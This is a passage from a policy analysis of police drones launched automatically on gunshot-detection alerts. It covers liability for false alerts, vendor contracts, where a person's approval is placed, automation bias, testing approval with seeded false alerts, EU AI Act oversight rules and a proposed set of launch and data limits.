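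False alerts still add to the risk the city takes. If one flight in 100,000 injured somebody, launching on all of New York's alerts at the June 2023 rate would cause an injury about every nine years. Nearly nine in ten of those injuries would happen on flights where police confirmed no shooting. A bystander's lawyer could use such an estimate to argue that the trigger rule was careless, although immunity for policy choices might block the claim.

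### If police stop the wrong people

If the drone lands safely but officers stop and search the two runners, the manufacturer's responsibility is no longer in question, and the analyst's message becomes the most important evidence.

| Party | What it controlled | What it must explain | When it may have to pay | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Analyst | The description of the runners | Why an unconfirmed alert became "a shooting" | In the US, if the message helped violate a clearly established right | The video and radio recording |
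| Officers | The decision to stop and search | What they knew and why they didn't just ask questions | In the US, if the right was clearly established, though the employer often reimburses them | Body-camera video and stop reports |
| City or police force | Training, message wording and the trigger rule | Why its alerts lead to stops | In the US, if its policy caused the stop; in Europe, under national police or data law | Written policies and complaints about earlier stops |
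| Alert vendor | The alert and any claims about its accuracy | How often fireworks cause alerts | Mostly through its contract with the city | The recording and error rates by type of alert |

Even if nobody has to compensate the runners, the city should tell them that a false alert started the events and who is responsible for the trigger rule. A good record makes this possible. *Responsibility in Machine Age Warfare* (2026), from DKI APCSS, a US Defense Department training centre, argues that an audit trail can provide the evidence to hold a commander responsible and doesn't excuse the commander. The same is true for police, as long as the record covers both the flight and the decision to adopt the rule.

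### What to put in writing before the first launch

Each trigger rule needs a document that names one person as its owner. The document might state that a particular captain is responsible for the rule that sends drones to alerts for multiple gunshots in one district, expects no more than 20 needless flights a month, and can suspend the rule at any time without asking anyone. The captain should sign it before the first launch, name a deputy, and agree to explain the rule to anyone it harms. The document should expire when the captain changes jobs or the vendor changes the software.

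The owner can't control the vendor's software, so the document should also cover the connections between companies. Matheson advises medical-device firms to settle who can change each piece of safety-critical software, who reviews its performance and who decides when to fix it. A city should do the same for the microphones, the drones and the link between them, and write the answers into its contracts.

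The contract also has to make the vendor answerable for false alerts. A city can't rely on the new European directive for this, because only individual people can claim under it. Sparrow's point about warnings also applies here. A vendor that discloses only that its alerts "may contain errors" shifts responsibility to the city without giving it enough information to accept that responsibility. The contract should state the expected precision for each type of alert and how the two sides will count unconfirmed alerts.

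New York's contract penalised missed shootings but not false alerts. Penalising only false alerts would be a mistake too, because the vendor could avoid them by reporting almost nothing. Suppose instead that the vendor owes the city a credit of F for each false alert and M for each missed shooting. If a sound has probability p of being gunfire, issuing an alert costs the vendor (1 − p)F on average, and staying silent costs it pM. The vendor therefore does better by issuing an alert when:

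p > F ÷ (F + M)

If the vendor must credit the city $100 for each false alert and $700 for each missed shooting, it should issue an alert whenever the probability of a shooting is above 12.5%. A city that wants drones to launch only above 50% should make the credits equal. The city and the vendor would need to agree on how to establish what happened, such as by checking a random sample of sounds against street-camera video, since neither should decide disputed cases alone.

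The vendor should also have to announce software changes early enough for the city to test them, keep the original recordings, and hand over its records when somebody makes a claim. If a defect in its alerts leads to a successful lawsuit, it should reimburse the city. The contract should require insurance so that the vendor can pay, and it shouldn't cap the vendor's liability at a few months' fees.

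## Deciding where a person must approve and testing whether approval works

A captain can sign a trigger rule and take responsibility for the flights it causes without seeing any of the alerts. If a city wants a person to check individual alerts, it can place the check before the alert goes out, before the drone takes off, during the flight, or before anyone acts on the footage.

| Approval point | Errors a person can catch | Errors likely to get through | Added delay |
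|---|---|---|---|
| Before the alert | Fireworks, nail guns and other noises mistaken for gunfire | Noises that sound just like gunfire | Most of a minute |
| Before launch | Repeated alerts, a licensed firework display, an obviously wrong location | Anything that only a view of the scene would reveal | About 20 seconds |
| During flight | Visible fireworks, the wrong street, a phone mistaken for a gun | A wrong guess about why people are running | None |
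| Before follow-on action | A description that goes beyond the evidence | Misleading evidence that looks strong | Little or none if officers are still driving |

In the firework case, requiring approval before the stop could have helped a great deal, but requiring it before launch probably wouldn't have, because the pilot had no information beyond the same alert.

### What ShotSpotter's reviewers hear and decide

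Until 2011, local dispatchers and police judged each possible gunshot that ShotSpotter's microphones picked up. The company then hired its own reviewers. The BBC's *Inside the controversial US gunshot-detection firm* describes a reviewer whose computer pings when the software flags a possible shot. She listens to the recording, then studies its waveform.

According to SoundThinking, shots from one gun tend to have a steady rhythm and equal strength, while the bangs of firecrackers overlap and vary. Fireworks also often make a small bang before a loud one. A confidential manual obtained by the Associated Press mentions an audio pattern like "a sideways Christmas tree" and includes a question about whether the reviewer is completely certain the sound is gunfire. Under the manual, reviewers have broad discretion, and compelling audio can outweigh everything else.

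Reviewers reject nearly all the sounds they hear. On 4 and 5 July 2025, the system located 972,242 loud sounds across the country. Software discarded nearly 862,000, and reviewers checked the other 110,000 or so and published 2,117 of them, about 2%, as gunfire. In Chicago, over 11 months of 2021, reviewers rejected 648,332 of the software's gunfire classifications and accepted 43,060, according to Max (2023), in *SoundThinking’s Black-Box Gunshot Detection Method*. On those figures, launching a drone for every software classification would have meant about 2,070 flights a day in Chicago, compared with about 130 if drones launched only after a reviewer accepted the classification.

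SoundThinking has also said that its reviewers agree with the software more than 90% of the time, which is hard to reconcile with a 94% rejection rate. The two figures may cover different sounds, since reviewers also hear some that the software has labelled as fireworks. A city should ask separately how many gunfire labels and how many firework labels the reviewers reverse.

The Associated Press describes a reversal of the second kind in a 2020 murder case in Chicago. The software classified a sound as a firecracker with 98% confidence, and a reviewer relabelled it as a gunshot. Prosecutors used the alert against Michael Williams, who spent nearly a year in jail before a judge dismissed the case for lack of evidence. The reviewer may have been right about the sound, since somebody had been shot, but the case shows how much can depend on a judgement made in under a minute.

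Little is known about how accurate these judgements are. SoundThinking says each reviewer completes a two-month certification that requires 99% accuracy. Max, who heads the forensic science division of a public defender's office, cites two to six weeks of mentoring and a job advertisement that preferred call-centre experience. Training may have improved since he wrote. His more serious objection is that no independent party has tested the reviewers on sounds whose source was known.

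Even 99% accuracy would allow many false alerts. If the reviewers correctly identified 99% of the gunshots and 99% of the other noises they heard on those two days in July, then 2,117 alerts from 110,000 sounds would imply about 1,040 gunshots. The reviewers would have published about 1,030 of those and about 1,090 false alerts, so slightly more than half of the alerts would have been false. Reviewers may be much better than 99% at recognising fireworks, but a single accuracy figure doesn't show whether they are.

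SoundThinking's 97% accuracy claim counts only the errors that police clients report, according to the *Independent Audit of the ShotSpotter Accuracy, 2019-2022*, which SoundThinking commissioned from Edgeworth Economics. If officers find an empty street and don't report an error, the alert counts as correct.

Other forensic fields have tested human judgment better. Max describes a test in which 169 fingerprint examiners compared prints whose origin the researchers knew, and wrongly declared a match about once in 645 comparisons. A similar test could show whether reviewers improve on the software. Geoffrey Morrison, a forensic scientist who studies voice recognition, told the Associated Press that he didn't know whether they do. In a 2022 study he worked on, every human listener recognised voices less accurately than software did.

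Morrison also warned that mistakes become more likely under time pressure, and other experts thought it could push reviewers towards calling a sound a gunshot. A contract like New York's, which penalises missed shootings but not false alerts, also encourages this. Still, human review removes more than nine in ten candidate sounds, so it is probably worth a delay of most of a minute. A city shouldn't drop it until a controlled test shows that the software does as well alone.

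### How much time automatic launch saves

In 2024, Brookhaven's drones reached calls in 70 seconds on average and arrived first at 72% of them, according to CJTTEC, but a person chose each launch. Dallas Express' *New Drone Program* (2026) describes Fort Worth's drones as remotely piloted, so their 112-second average isn't a figure for automatic launch either. Fernández notes that Chula Vista reports about 97 seconds, and the Round Rock Police Department's *Drone as a First Responder Program* gives a typical time of under three minutes.

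These programmes differ too much in area and method to show how much time approval adds. Brookhaven covers 12 square miles from two rooftops, so its flights are short. The departments may also start timing at different moments. St. Louis counts from when a dispatcher sends out the call, while CJTTEC's description suggests that Brookhaven's 70 seconds may begin only after someone has authorised the launch, which would exclude the time spent deciding.

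Omaha gives a better basis for an estimate because its steps are timed separately. SoundThinking's *ShotSpotter and Drones as First Responder* reports that detection and review take roughly 60 seconds, a pilot can launch the drone in about 20, and the drone is typically on scene within 90. If the 90 seconds run from the alert, the flight takes about 70. The table shows how much time removing each check would save, assuming the software alone would need ten seconds to issue an alert. The last column uses the 2021 Chicago figures.

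| Who checks the alert | Time to alert | Decision and launch | Flight | Total | Launches per published alert |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reviewer and pilot | 60 s | 20 s | 70 s | 150 s | 1 at most |
| Reviewer only | 60 s | 0 s | 70 s | 130 s | 1 |
| Nobody | 10 s | 0 s | 70 s | 80 s | 16 |

Removing the pilot's decision saves at most 20 seconds, or 13% of the total time. Removing the reviewer saves another 50 seconds but sends drones out 16 times as often. No drone would be free for many of those alerts, so the average response to a real shooting could easily become slower.

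Somebody running at three metres a second gets 60 metres further away in 20 seconds. That may be enough to turn a corner, but a camera at 200 feet can usually see that far. A gunshot victim benefits from the earlier video only if it brings an ambulance sooner.

Distance from the dock often affects response time more than human approval does. Dallas's drones serve a two-mile radius around each fire station, according to Police1's *Inside Dallas PD's Drone as First Responder program*. At 20 metres a second, a drone needs about 160 seconds to fly two miles. A dock 400 metres closer would save 20 seconds, as much as launching automatically would, and a person could still refuse the launch.

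A department can measure how much time automatic launch would save by recording when each alert arrives, when the pilot approves it and when the drone takes off. It could also alternate weekly between approved and automatic launches and compare how quickly the drones arrive. Prosper, Texas, would be an interesting place to try this. Police1's *Case study* calls the town's programme fully autonomous, although that phrase doesn't establish who decides on each launch.

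### What a pilot needs to know before launch

Approval before launch improves precision only if the pilot refuses false alerts more often than true ones. If *p* is the precision of the alerts, *a* the share of true alerts the pilot approves and *f* the share of false ones, then:

precision after approval = *ap* ÷ (*ap* + *f*(1 − *p*))

When *a* and *f* are equal, they cancel out and precision stays at *p*. The table starts from the rough estimate of 35% for Fayetteville's sensor-only alerts. The approval rates are invented to show the effect of better information.

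| What the pilot can check | True alerts approved | False alerts approved | Precision of flights | Per 100 alerts: needless flights | Per 100 alerts: real events refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The alert only | 90% | 90% | 35% | 58.5 | 3.5 |
| The recording and the 911 log | 90% | 60% | 45% | 39 | 3.5 |
| A live street camera | 90% | 20% | 71% | 13 | 3.5 |

A pilot who sees only a map pin and the words "multiple gunshots" is in the first row. The pilot can refuse to launch in high wind, but can only guess whether the gunfire was real. ShotSpotter's alerts include an audio file, which helps a little, though a pilot who listens to it would be repeating the reviewer's job with less training. A street camera or a list of licensed firework displays adds evidence the reviewer didn't have.

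Refusing real events also has a cost. Using B for the benefit of a flight to a real event and C for the cost of a needless one, as in the launch threshold, and ignoring the delay, approval is worthwhile when:

(1 − *f*) ÷ (1 − *a*) > *p*B ÷ ((1 − *p*)C)

The left side is how many times more often the pilot refuses false alerts than true ones. If B is nine times C and precision is 35%, this ratio must be at least 4.8 for asking the pilot to be better than launching automatically. The ratio is 8 for the pilot with the street camera, but only 4 for the pilot with the recording and the 911 log. A city that values fast help that highly would do better to launch automatically than to ask the second pilot, unless state law requires a person to decide.

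### How often people accept a wrong recommendation

Even a well-informed person may accept a wrong recommendation because a machine made it. Psychologists call this automation bias. Recent experiments find it in a minority of decisions, but the conditions in those experiments were not much like a police control room.

*What is Human in Judgment?* (2026) tested automation bias in US Army cadets at West Point and members of the public, who each made an identification before receiving advice from an AI system. Cadets switched to a wrong answer that the AI had recommended in 9.0% of cases, and members of the public did so in 3.9%. The experiment didn't measure how often people failed to notice something the AI had missed, which is also a form of automation bias.

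*Stuck on Suggestions* (2026) reports a similar rate in pathology, where specialists assess tissue samples. In 38 of 560 assessments, or about 7%, wrong AI advice led the specialist to abandon a correct judgement. Time pressure didn't make this more frequent, but it made the resulting errors worse. Some earlier studies found that people rely more on automation when hurried, while others found that they rely on it less.

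A pilot approving a launch may do much worse than 7%. The people in both experiments had looked at the evidence and formed a view before they saw the advice. A pilot usually learns of the sound from the alert, so the pilot has no earlier judgement to defend. The experiments therefore support asking reviewers to record their own opinion before they see the software's label. But in ShotSpotter's review room, the reviewer already knows from the ping that the software has flagged possible gunfire.

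Refusing a drone launch should take no more clicks than approving it. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes a randomised experiment in which 2,784 people checked suggested labels for data. They were less likely to correct wrong suggestions when correcting took extra effort, or when they had a favourable view of AI. A drone system that lets a pilot approve with one click but requires a written reason for refusing will probably get too many approvals.

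Some evidence suggests that professionals doing their own jobs are less susceptible to automation bias. The *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) found the bias in nine studies and not in four. Several of the nine used online workers with no stake in the task. Where experts did realistic work, the bias was much weaker or absent. But Max cites research in which fingerprint examiners looked less carefully at some candidates because of where software had placed them in a list.

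Experienced dispatchers may therefore resist bad alerts better than volunteers in an experiment. But a dispatcher who approves 31 launches a day and never learns which were needless has little more reason to be careful than an online worker paid by the task. Telling approvers what officers found after each alert would give them a reason and a chance to improve.

### Checking during the flight

With a view from the air, people can correct mistakes that nobody could catch from a sound. Police1 describes a call in Dallas about an angry man waving a gun in the street. The drone pilot saw that he was holding a phone, and the officers on their way turned off their lights and sirens.

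Drones in Arlington, Texas, answered at least 185 reports of illegal fireworks on one July 4, and the city closed nearly 80% of them without sending anyone, according to WFAA's *Arlington officials used drones to stop illegal fireworks shows. Did it work?*. This suggests that drone operators can recognise fireworks when they expect them. After a gunshot alert, they would expect a shooting, which would make the same video easier to misread.

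Police1's *The hidden return on DFR* reports that a drone's view led Cincinnati's police department to call off an officer 21% of the time, according to an official at a conference session sponsored by the drone maker Skydio. These were mostly responses to calls from people, such as reports of crashed cars that had since driven away. The figure doesn't show how many of the cancelled trips officers should have made.

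A city can have a person decide during the flight, so that the decision doesn't delay the launch. The drone takes off when the alert arrives, and a person spends the next 70 seconds checking street cameras and 911 calls. The drone's camera stays pointed at the horizon until that person approves filming, and if they refuse or don't answer, the drone returns. A false alert then causes an unnecessary flight but produces no close video of anyone. This wouldn't satisfy a state law that requires someone to judge the emergency before take-off.

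Whether approval works also depends on the person noticing in time. In *Edge-Native, Behavior-Adaptive Drone System for Wildlife Monitoring*, Kline, Katole and colleagues (2025) examined recordings of drones filming zebras, giraffes and wild horses. When people flew the drones manually, the animals were disturbed for an average of 14 seconds per mission, because a pilot can't easily steer and watch a whole herd at once. Kline and colleagues projected that automatic warnings would cut this to one second. The projection assumes that the operator responds within five seconds, but they didn't measure response times. A police department should measure them, especially if one pilot supervises several drones.

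### Approval before anyone acts on the video

The best numerical result for mandatory human review comes from a simulation that had no human participants. *Governance-Constrained Agentic AI* (Akarma, Syed and colleagues, 2026) simulated a wildfire-warning system with drones, ground sensors and satellite data. Software sent the drones to suspicious places and estimated the chance of a fire, but it couldn't issue a public warning until a reviewer had approved it with a digital signature. With this system, 6% of public alerts were false, compared with 22% for a system that adapted its patrols in the same way but didn't require approval.

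The simulated reviewer was a piece of code that took 30 seconds on average. The paper doesn't state how often it was right, although the result depends heavily on that. The simulation therefore shows what a reviewer of a given accuracy could achieve, but it doesn't show how well an actual person would do. The comparison system lacked a step in which drones collected more evidence, so the improvement can't be attributed to human review alone. But when Akarma and colleagues removed only the review, false alerts more than tripled.

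The simulation also supports requiring a person's approval before warning the public, but not before sending drones. The drones moved without approval, and the reviewer made a decision only after they had gathered evidence. Review took about 28% of the time from sensing to warning. A fire service might reasonably accept that delay, because a false evacuation does much more harm than a needless flight over a forest.

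*UAV-SwarmAgent* (Sautenkov, Yaqoot and colleagues, October 2026), a study of drone swarms, leaves open whether actual operators would catch the errors. In the system it describes, an operator types one sentence, such as a request to check houses for fire. Software then chooses places to inspect and sends up to five drones, each of which reports video frames that seem to show the incident. The drones found the incident in 244 of 255 simulated missions.

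The operator would still have a lot of checking to do. A mission produced a median of 37 reported frames. For wildfires, the median share that showed the fire was 57%, so an operator with 37 frames might have to reject about 16. The operator could also check the planned route on a map before launch. In five of the 11 failed missions, the route passed nowhere near the incident, and an attentive person might have noticed that no drone would visit one of the houses. In the other six, a drone flew over the incident but reported no frame of it, so an operator who saw only the reported frames couldn't have caught the error.

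The study had no human participants. Sautenkov and colleagues say the first question for a follow-up is whether operators catch such errors and how much effort it takes. A police department that relies on analysts to spot mistakes in drone video needs to answer the same question.

A person usually has more time to approve a stop than to give the other three approvals. New York's officers reached the scene within four minutes of an alert on average. If a drone arrived after 90 seconds, a supervisor would have about two and a half minutes to review its video before the patrol car arrived. In the firework case, that would be enough time to correct the analyst's message before officers acted on it.

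A city that can add only one new check should put it before police stop anyone. A mistaken stop can put two innocent people in front of armed officers, while a mistaken launch wastes a flight and a few minutes of video.

### What the EU AI Act requires

The EU AI Act requires human oversight of AI systems that it classes as high-risk. Annex III, point 5(d), covers systems intended to evaluate and classify emergency calls from people, to dispatch emergency first response services, including police, or to set priorities for dispatching them.

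A gunshot alert isn't a call from a person, so a sensor-launched drone would be covered only by the wording on dispatch. It arguably fits that wording, because the software determines that police will respond, where they will go and how soon, and police forces call these drones first responders. The Act's recitals justify the category on the grounds that such decisions are critical to people's lives, health and property.

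On the other hand, a court might regard a camera drone as a sensor that informs a dispatcher rather than as a response service, because it can't treat a wound or arrest anybody. This argument is strongest when a dispatcher decides independently whether to send officers, and weak if the alert sends a patrol car along with the drone. The Act also exempts some listed systems that do only a narrow procedural or preparatory task and pose no significant risk, unless they profile people. A simple radar that follows fixed rules may not count as AI at all.

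No court appears to have decided whether the high-risk rules apply to a police force that uses AI to launch drones on gunshot alerts. Such a force should probably plan for them, because the drone is part of an emergency response and the software determines when that response begins.

Article 14 requires the provider to design a high-risk system so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use. They must be able to understand the system's limits, notice when it malfunctions, interpret its output correctly and remain aware of automation bias. They must also be able to disregard or reverse the output and stop the system safely. Under Article 26, the organisation using the system must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority.

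Neither article requires a person to approve each launch. Oversight must be proportionate to the risk and to the system's autonomy. A pilot who can recall a drone in flight may therefore be enough for a short camera flight, but a supervisor with 20 drones on screen and no time to look at any of them probably wouldn't be. Only remote biometric identification, such as facial recognition at a distance, generally requires confirmation by two people.

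Adding an approval button wouldn't prove compliance. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) describes approving each action as the strongest and slowest form of control, and warns that it becomes rubber-stamping when there are too many actions to approve.

Amendments adopted in 2026 postponed these requirements for Annex III systems from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027. A force that signs a multi-year contract now should still include them in it, since the vendor may otherwise charge extra to add an override later.

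### Testing approval with known false alerts

A department can find out whether approval works by mixing known false alerts with real ones and counting how many of the false ones its staff refuse. Airports test baggage screeners similarly, by inserting images of fake weapons into X-rays of passengers' bags.

For these tests, the department needs recordings of sounds whose source is certain. Its own flights will supply some, such as a recording from an alert where the drone filmed people lighting firework rockets. It also needs recordings of real gunfire, from alerts where officers later found casings, because otherwise a pilot who refused every launch would get a perfect score. Each test should look exactly like a live alert and include whatever the pilot would normally have, such as stored video from the nearest street camera. The software must block the launch if the pilot approves a test,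 and no test should reach officers on patrol.

Suppose the department seeds 60 false alerts and its pilots refuse 45, or 75%, with a margin of error of about 11 percentage points. Suppose they also refuse 6 of 60 real alerts, or 10%. They refuse false alerts 7.5 times as often as real ones, so their approval improves the decision even in the demanding example where B is nine times C. If they had refused 10% of both, approval would add 20 seconds to each launch without improving the decision.

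Testing takes longer in a small city. If one in every 20 alerts is a seeded false one, a system as busy as New York's produces 60 seeded alerts in about six weeks. Pueblo has between four and five alerts a day, so reaching 60 would take about four months even if one in ten were seeded. Seeding more often would be quicker, but pilots might become suspicious and behave differently. The tests should include late nights and busy hours, when people are most likely to stop checking, and should pause whenever a real alert is waiting.

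The test can also measure automation bias if the department shows a random half of the seeded recordings with the software's label "multiple gunshots" and the other half with no label. If pilots approve 50% of the labelled false alerts and 20% of the unlabelled ones, the label caused the difference. The department could then hide the label until the pilot has listened to the recording.

The same method works at the other approval points. A city can test the vendor's reviewers without the vendor's help by setting off fireworks at known places and counting how many produce an alert. It would need a permit and would have to warn dispatchers and officers first. This tests the software and the reviewers together, which is the right test because the drone responds to their combined output. To test the decision before a stop, the city can have supervisors review stored videos with invented alerts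 attached.

*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* recommends training overseers on cases where the system is known to be wrong and ensuring that overriding it doesn't harm their careers. Seeded alerts can serve both purposes if the department tells pilots the correct answer soon afterwards and uses the results to fix the process before judging individuals. A pilot who faces questions for rejecting an alert about a real shooting, but never for approving one caused by a firework, has good reason to approve everything.

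## Setting rules for triggers, records, audits and suspension

Police had to deal with unreliable machines long before drones. *Burglary reduction and improved police performance through private alarm response* (Blackstone, Hakim and Meehan, 2020) reports that 94–99% of the burglar alarms police attend in the United States are false. Police and city councils have written rules to deal with false alarms, and a city can borrow from those rules for its drones, although none of the comparisons holds in every respect.

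### How police limit their response to alarms

In England, Wales and Northern Ireland, police normally respond to a monitored burglar alarm only after a second signal. The Fire Protection Association's buyers' guide, *Intruder alarm systems* (2022), says the monitoring centre must receive two or more alarm signals within a set time. Since 2021, installers have been able to use video or sound as confirmation instead. The two signals must also be independent. Under the British test in ManualsLib's *Appendix 4*, from an alarm maker's manual, the detectors must either use different technologies or cover different areas.

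Gunshot microphones could never pass that test by themselves, because their coverage has to overlap. A 911 call or a street camera would count as a second source, but requiring one could stop the system from sending a drone to a real shooting. A gunshot is over in an instant and often nobody calls 911, whereas a burglar walking through a building will usually set off another detector.

British police also stop responding to alarms that repeatedly produce false calls. Under the national policy in *Police Requirements & Response to Security Systems* (Watson, 2017), the owner gets a written warning after two false calls in 12 months, and police withdraw their response after three. For a hold-up button, which a person presses when threatened, police withdraw their response after two. The owner of a modern system can usually have the response restored by fixing the cause and going 90 days without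 another false call. Devon & Cornwall Police (2024) quoted the same limits in a reply to a freedom-of-information request.

This policy treats an alarm with no sign of damage or entry as false unless somebody proves otherwise. The 2025 edition kept that presumption but no longer applies it to line faults, according to a list of changes from NSI (2025), an inspectorate for security firms. SoundThinking's accuracy figure is based on the opposite presumption, that an alert is correct unless somebody proves otherwise.

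A limit of three false calls makes sense for one shop but is too low for a city's microphones. Under the British presumption, New York would have reached it in under three hours, so a city's limit should be a percentage. The penalty doesn't suit a city either, because a shopkeeper can fix the alarm, whereas residents would lose protection because of microphones they didn't install. A city with too many false alerts should stop launching drones automatically but keep responding to gunfire.

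Some American cities have adopted "verified response", under which police attend a burglar alarm only after a person or a camera has confirmed a problem. Salt Lake City began in December 2000, and private guards made most of the checks there. Blackstone and colleagues collected figures from eight cities.

| City | False alarms in the year before | Two years after | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Milwaukee | 16,343 | 530 | −97% |
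| Salt Lake City | 9,439 | 803 | −92% |
| Burien, Washington | 1,041 | 119 | −89% |
| Dallas | 57,307 | 31,358 (one year after) | −45% |
| Breckenridge, Colorado | 738 | 562 | −24% |
| Lakewood, Colorado | 7,111 | 5,979 | −16% |
| Aurora, Colorado | 14,311 | 13,180 | −8% |
| Broomfield, Colorado | 2,508 | 2,334 | −7% |

How strictly each city defines verification may explain part of this range, which is too wide for the policy's name to account for. Under an ordinance in Redlands, California, reproduced in American Legal Publishing's *Verified Response Required*, a company that reports a verified alarm is initially presumed to have verified it. Sandy Springs, Georgia, fines the alarm company for unverified calls, as The Atlanta Journal-Constitution reported, which gives the company a reason to check.

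Salt Lake City Police Department's *Verified Response* reports that the change freed 8,482 officer-hours in its first year, or about one hour for each trip avoided. Police also reached other urgent calls faster, by nearly a minute according to the department and by two minutes according to the city's submission to POP Center's *Excellence in Problem-Oriented Policing* (2001). Blackstone and colleagues compared the city with similar ones that had kept the old system and found that the new policy was associated with 26% fewer burglaries. SecurityInfoWatch's *Verified Response Law Isn't Working*, an opinion column, objected after five years that crime was no lower. Blackstone's study is better evidence than the column because it estimates what would have happened without the policy, though it does so for only one city.

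Police trips fell by 90%, but the number of valid alarms officers attended also fell, from 64 in 2000 to five in 2001, and 99% of the alarms they attended were still false. Many of the remaining alarms were probably panic and robbery buttons, which police still answered without verification. Police may also have stopped counting real burglaries as alarms when guards phoned them in. The figures don't show how many real burglaries police missed under the new rule, so a city that restricts drone launches should record what officers find after alerts that don't launch a drone.

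Verified response, in which a guard checks an alarm before police officers respond, partly supports automatic launch because a drone can do that check. But unlike the guard, who visits a building whose owner pays for the service, the drone films people who never asked for it.

Under AVS-01, the American alarm industry's scoring standard, monitoring staff assign each alarm a level from 0 to 4. Level 0 needs no call to the police, and level 1 is an alarm with little or no other information. At level 2, somebody is probably there, but their intent is unknown. Level 3 is a threat to property, and level 4 is a threat to life. Each police department decides how to respond to each level. A gunshot alert with no accompanying call fits this scale badly because it reports a level 4 danger with level 1 evidence. Drone software should therefore show the pilot how serious the event would be if real and,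 separately, how strong the evidence is.

Rescue services have a similar problem with distress beacons, which sailors, pilots and hikers often set off by accident. A satellite relays the beacon's coded identity to a rescue centre, where staff look up the owner and telephone the emergency contacts, who may know whether a boat is at home or overdue. Staff treat the signal as real until they learn otherwise, and can get an aircraft ready while they call. Gunshot alerts differ in that there is no registered owner to telephone. Beacon owners also want rescuers to find them, so a needless flight wastes fuel and puts a crew at risk but doesn't invade anyone's privacy. A city can still check an alert while the response is getting under way, as rescue staff do.

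### What vendors, police and civil-liberties groups want

The most direct case for automatic launch comes from Charlton, a marketing manager at the drone maker Skydio. In *A letter to the American public*, Charlton argues that gunfire sensors can put a drone in the air "before a 911 call has even been made". Charlton notes that a total of 1,201 officers and members of the public died in gun-related incidents in 2022, and believes many would have lived if officers had known more beforehand. But if a pilot approves the launch, officers get the same view only about 20 seconds later, so the argument supports having drones much more strongly than it supports removing the pilot's decision.

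Charlton wrote soon after San Francisco voted for police drones in March 2024, and expected some cities to start launching drones automatically in response to gunfire that year. Such launches are still rare. Police Chief Magazine's *All the Buzz About Drones as First Responders* also stresses officer safety, and reports that drones remove the need to send an officer to about 24% of calls. It doesn't argue separately for automatic launch, and its figure doesn't come from sensor alerts.

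Civil-liberties groups mostly object to how police acquire and use drones, whether a person or an automated system launches them. Since 2011 the ACLU has argued that police should fly a drone only with a warrant, in an emergency, or when they have specific grounds to expect evidence of a particular crime, and that elected representatives should write the policy. *Police drones could soon crisscross the skies* (Los Angeles Times, 2023) reported the ACLU's warning that year that cities needed to prepare for many more police drones. A trigger rule could meet the ACLU's test only if an alert by itself amounts to an emergency, which is doubtful for a single loud bang.

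EFF objects to gunshot triggers because drones would gather wherever the microphones are, and a disproportionate number of the microphones are in Black communities. It also wants residents to have a say before police buy anything, and cities to be ready to end a programme that isn't working. S.T.O.P. (2024), a New York privacy group, called the city's plan to send drones to ShotSpotter alerts a publicity stunt that relied on a discredited vendor.

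State drone laws rarely mention automatic launch, so local policy usually governs it. California's AB 481 requires police to give notice and adopt a policy before acquiring drones, and to report on their use every year. A city council can use that process to forbid automatic launch or set conditions on it.

Berkeley's draft policy would in effect forbid automatic dispatch, because the watch commander, the police chief and the city manager must all approve each use of a drone. UC Berkeley's Criminal Law & Justice Center (2026), which reviewed the draft for the city's police oversight board, lists this requirement as a strength. It would certainly prevent some needless flights, but getting three approvals would take too long to help most gunshot victims.

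The center recommended that Berkeley reject the whole programme, partly because of results from San Francisco. For crimes where police there often used drones, the yearly improvement in the share of cases solved was 0.6 percentage points larger after drones arrived than before. For other crimes, it was 5.9 points larger, but the center acknowledges that a jump in solved arsons drove this figure. Without arson, the improvement for other crimes was 0.9 points smaller than before, so the results don't show whether drones help. The center's fallback proposal, which doesn't depend on these results, is for the council to set the criteria for success by ordinance before a 12-month trial that would end automatically.

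### Why the strictest rules should apply after launch

European law already requires police surveillance to be necessary and proportionate. A city should also require more evidence before taking actions that are harder to undo. It can recall a drone within a minute and delete the video within a week, but it can't undo a search at gunpoint or be sure of retrieving a video it has sent to another agency.

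This is a reason to launch on weaker evidence than police need to follow or stop somebody, but flights can still do harm. Deleting the videos won't undo the effect of constant visits to one block, so a city also needs to limit how often it sends drones there.

Police can object that strict rules will lead to deaths when an alert is real. Pueblo has almost 1,400 alerts a year without a 911 call. If police identified a victim after 0.5% of them, as in Fayetteville, the sensors alone would report about seven shootings with victims a year. A rule that kept the drone in its dock for half of those alerts would leave three or four of these shootings without an early view from the air. Officers would still go, so the city would lose only the drone's help, such as showing an ambulance crew which yard to enter. That help could occasionally save a life, and the council should admit this when it votes.

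Loose rules can also lead to deaths, by delaying help for other emergencies or by sending armed officers who expect a gunman to what turns out to be fireworks. The objection that strict rules can lead to deaths is much weaker against limits on what happens after launch. Victims do not die because software is barred from following people or because police deleted a video of an empty street. A city that fears missing victims should therefore loosen the rules for launching and keep the later limits.

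### A rule set for gunshot alerts

Automatic launch should be allowed only for alerts that suggest an immediate danger to life. A gunshot alert could qualify if it is for multiple shots and a trained reviewer has accepted it, or if a 911 caller or a camera supports it. Smoke alerts in a forest could qualify too, since few people live under the flight path. Licence-plate alerts shouldn't qualify, because a person can compare the image with the wanted list in seconds and the drone would be pursuing an identifiable driver. Around July 4 and New Year's Eve, when a smaller share of gunshot alerts is confirmed, a person should approve every launch.

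Each type of alert also needs a minimum precision, the share of alerts that lead to a useful flight. The minimum follows from the launch threshold, so a city that thinks the benefit of a useful flight is twice the harm of a needless one needs a precision above one in three. The city should measure precision on its own streets before the first automatic launch and not accept the vendor's national figure, which may come from quieter or better-covered places.

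While a drone flies to an alert, its camera should point at the horizon and record nothing, because the people below have no connection with the alert. The city should also switch off any software that reads licence plates from the air. EFF reports that Flock turned its drones into "flying ALPRs" (automated licence-plate readers) last year, so a drone flying to a gunshot alert could otherwise log every car along its route.

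Until a person takes over, the drone may fly to the location, hover at a set height and avoid obstacles. It shouldn't zoom in, listen, follow anyone or use a loudspeaker. If nobody takes over within a minute of its arrival, it should return to its base. In the firework case, these limits would give an analyst time to look for people lighting rockets before the camera turned to the two runners.

Software should take no follow-on action, such as starting a pursuit, running faces or plates through a database, or sending officers a description of a suspect. An analyst who wants the drone to follow somebody should have to name evidence against that person other than the alert.

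If officers find no evidence and stop nobody, the department should delete the video within seven days, which leaves time for a witness to come forward or for someone to find a shell casing in daylight. The same deadline should cover unconfirmed alerts, or the department would keep most of its videos. The department can keep sound recordings that contain no speech for testing its pilots.

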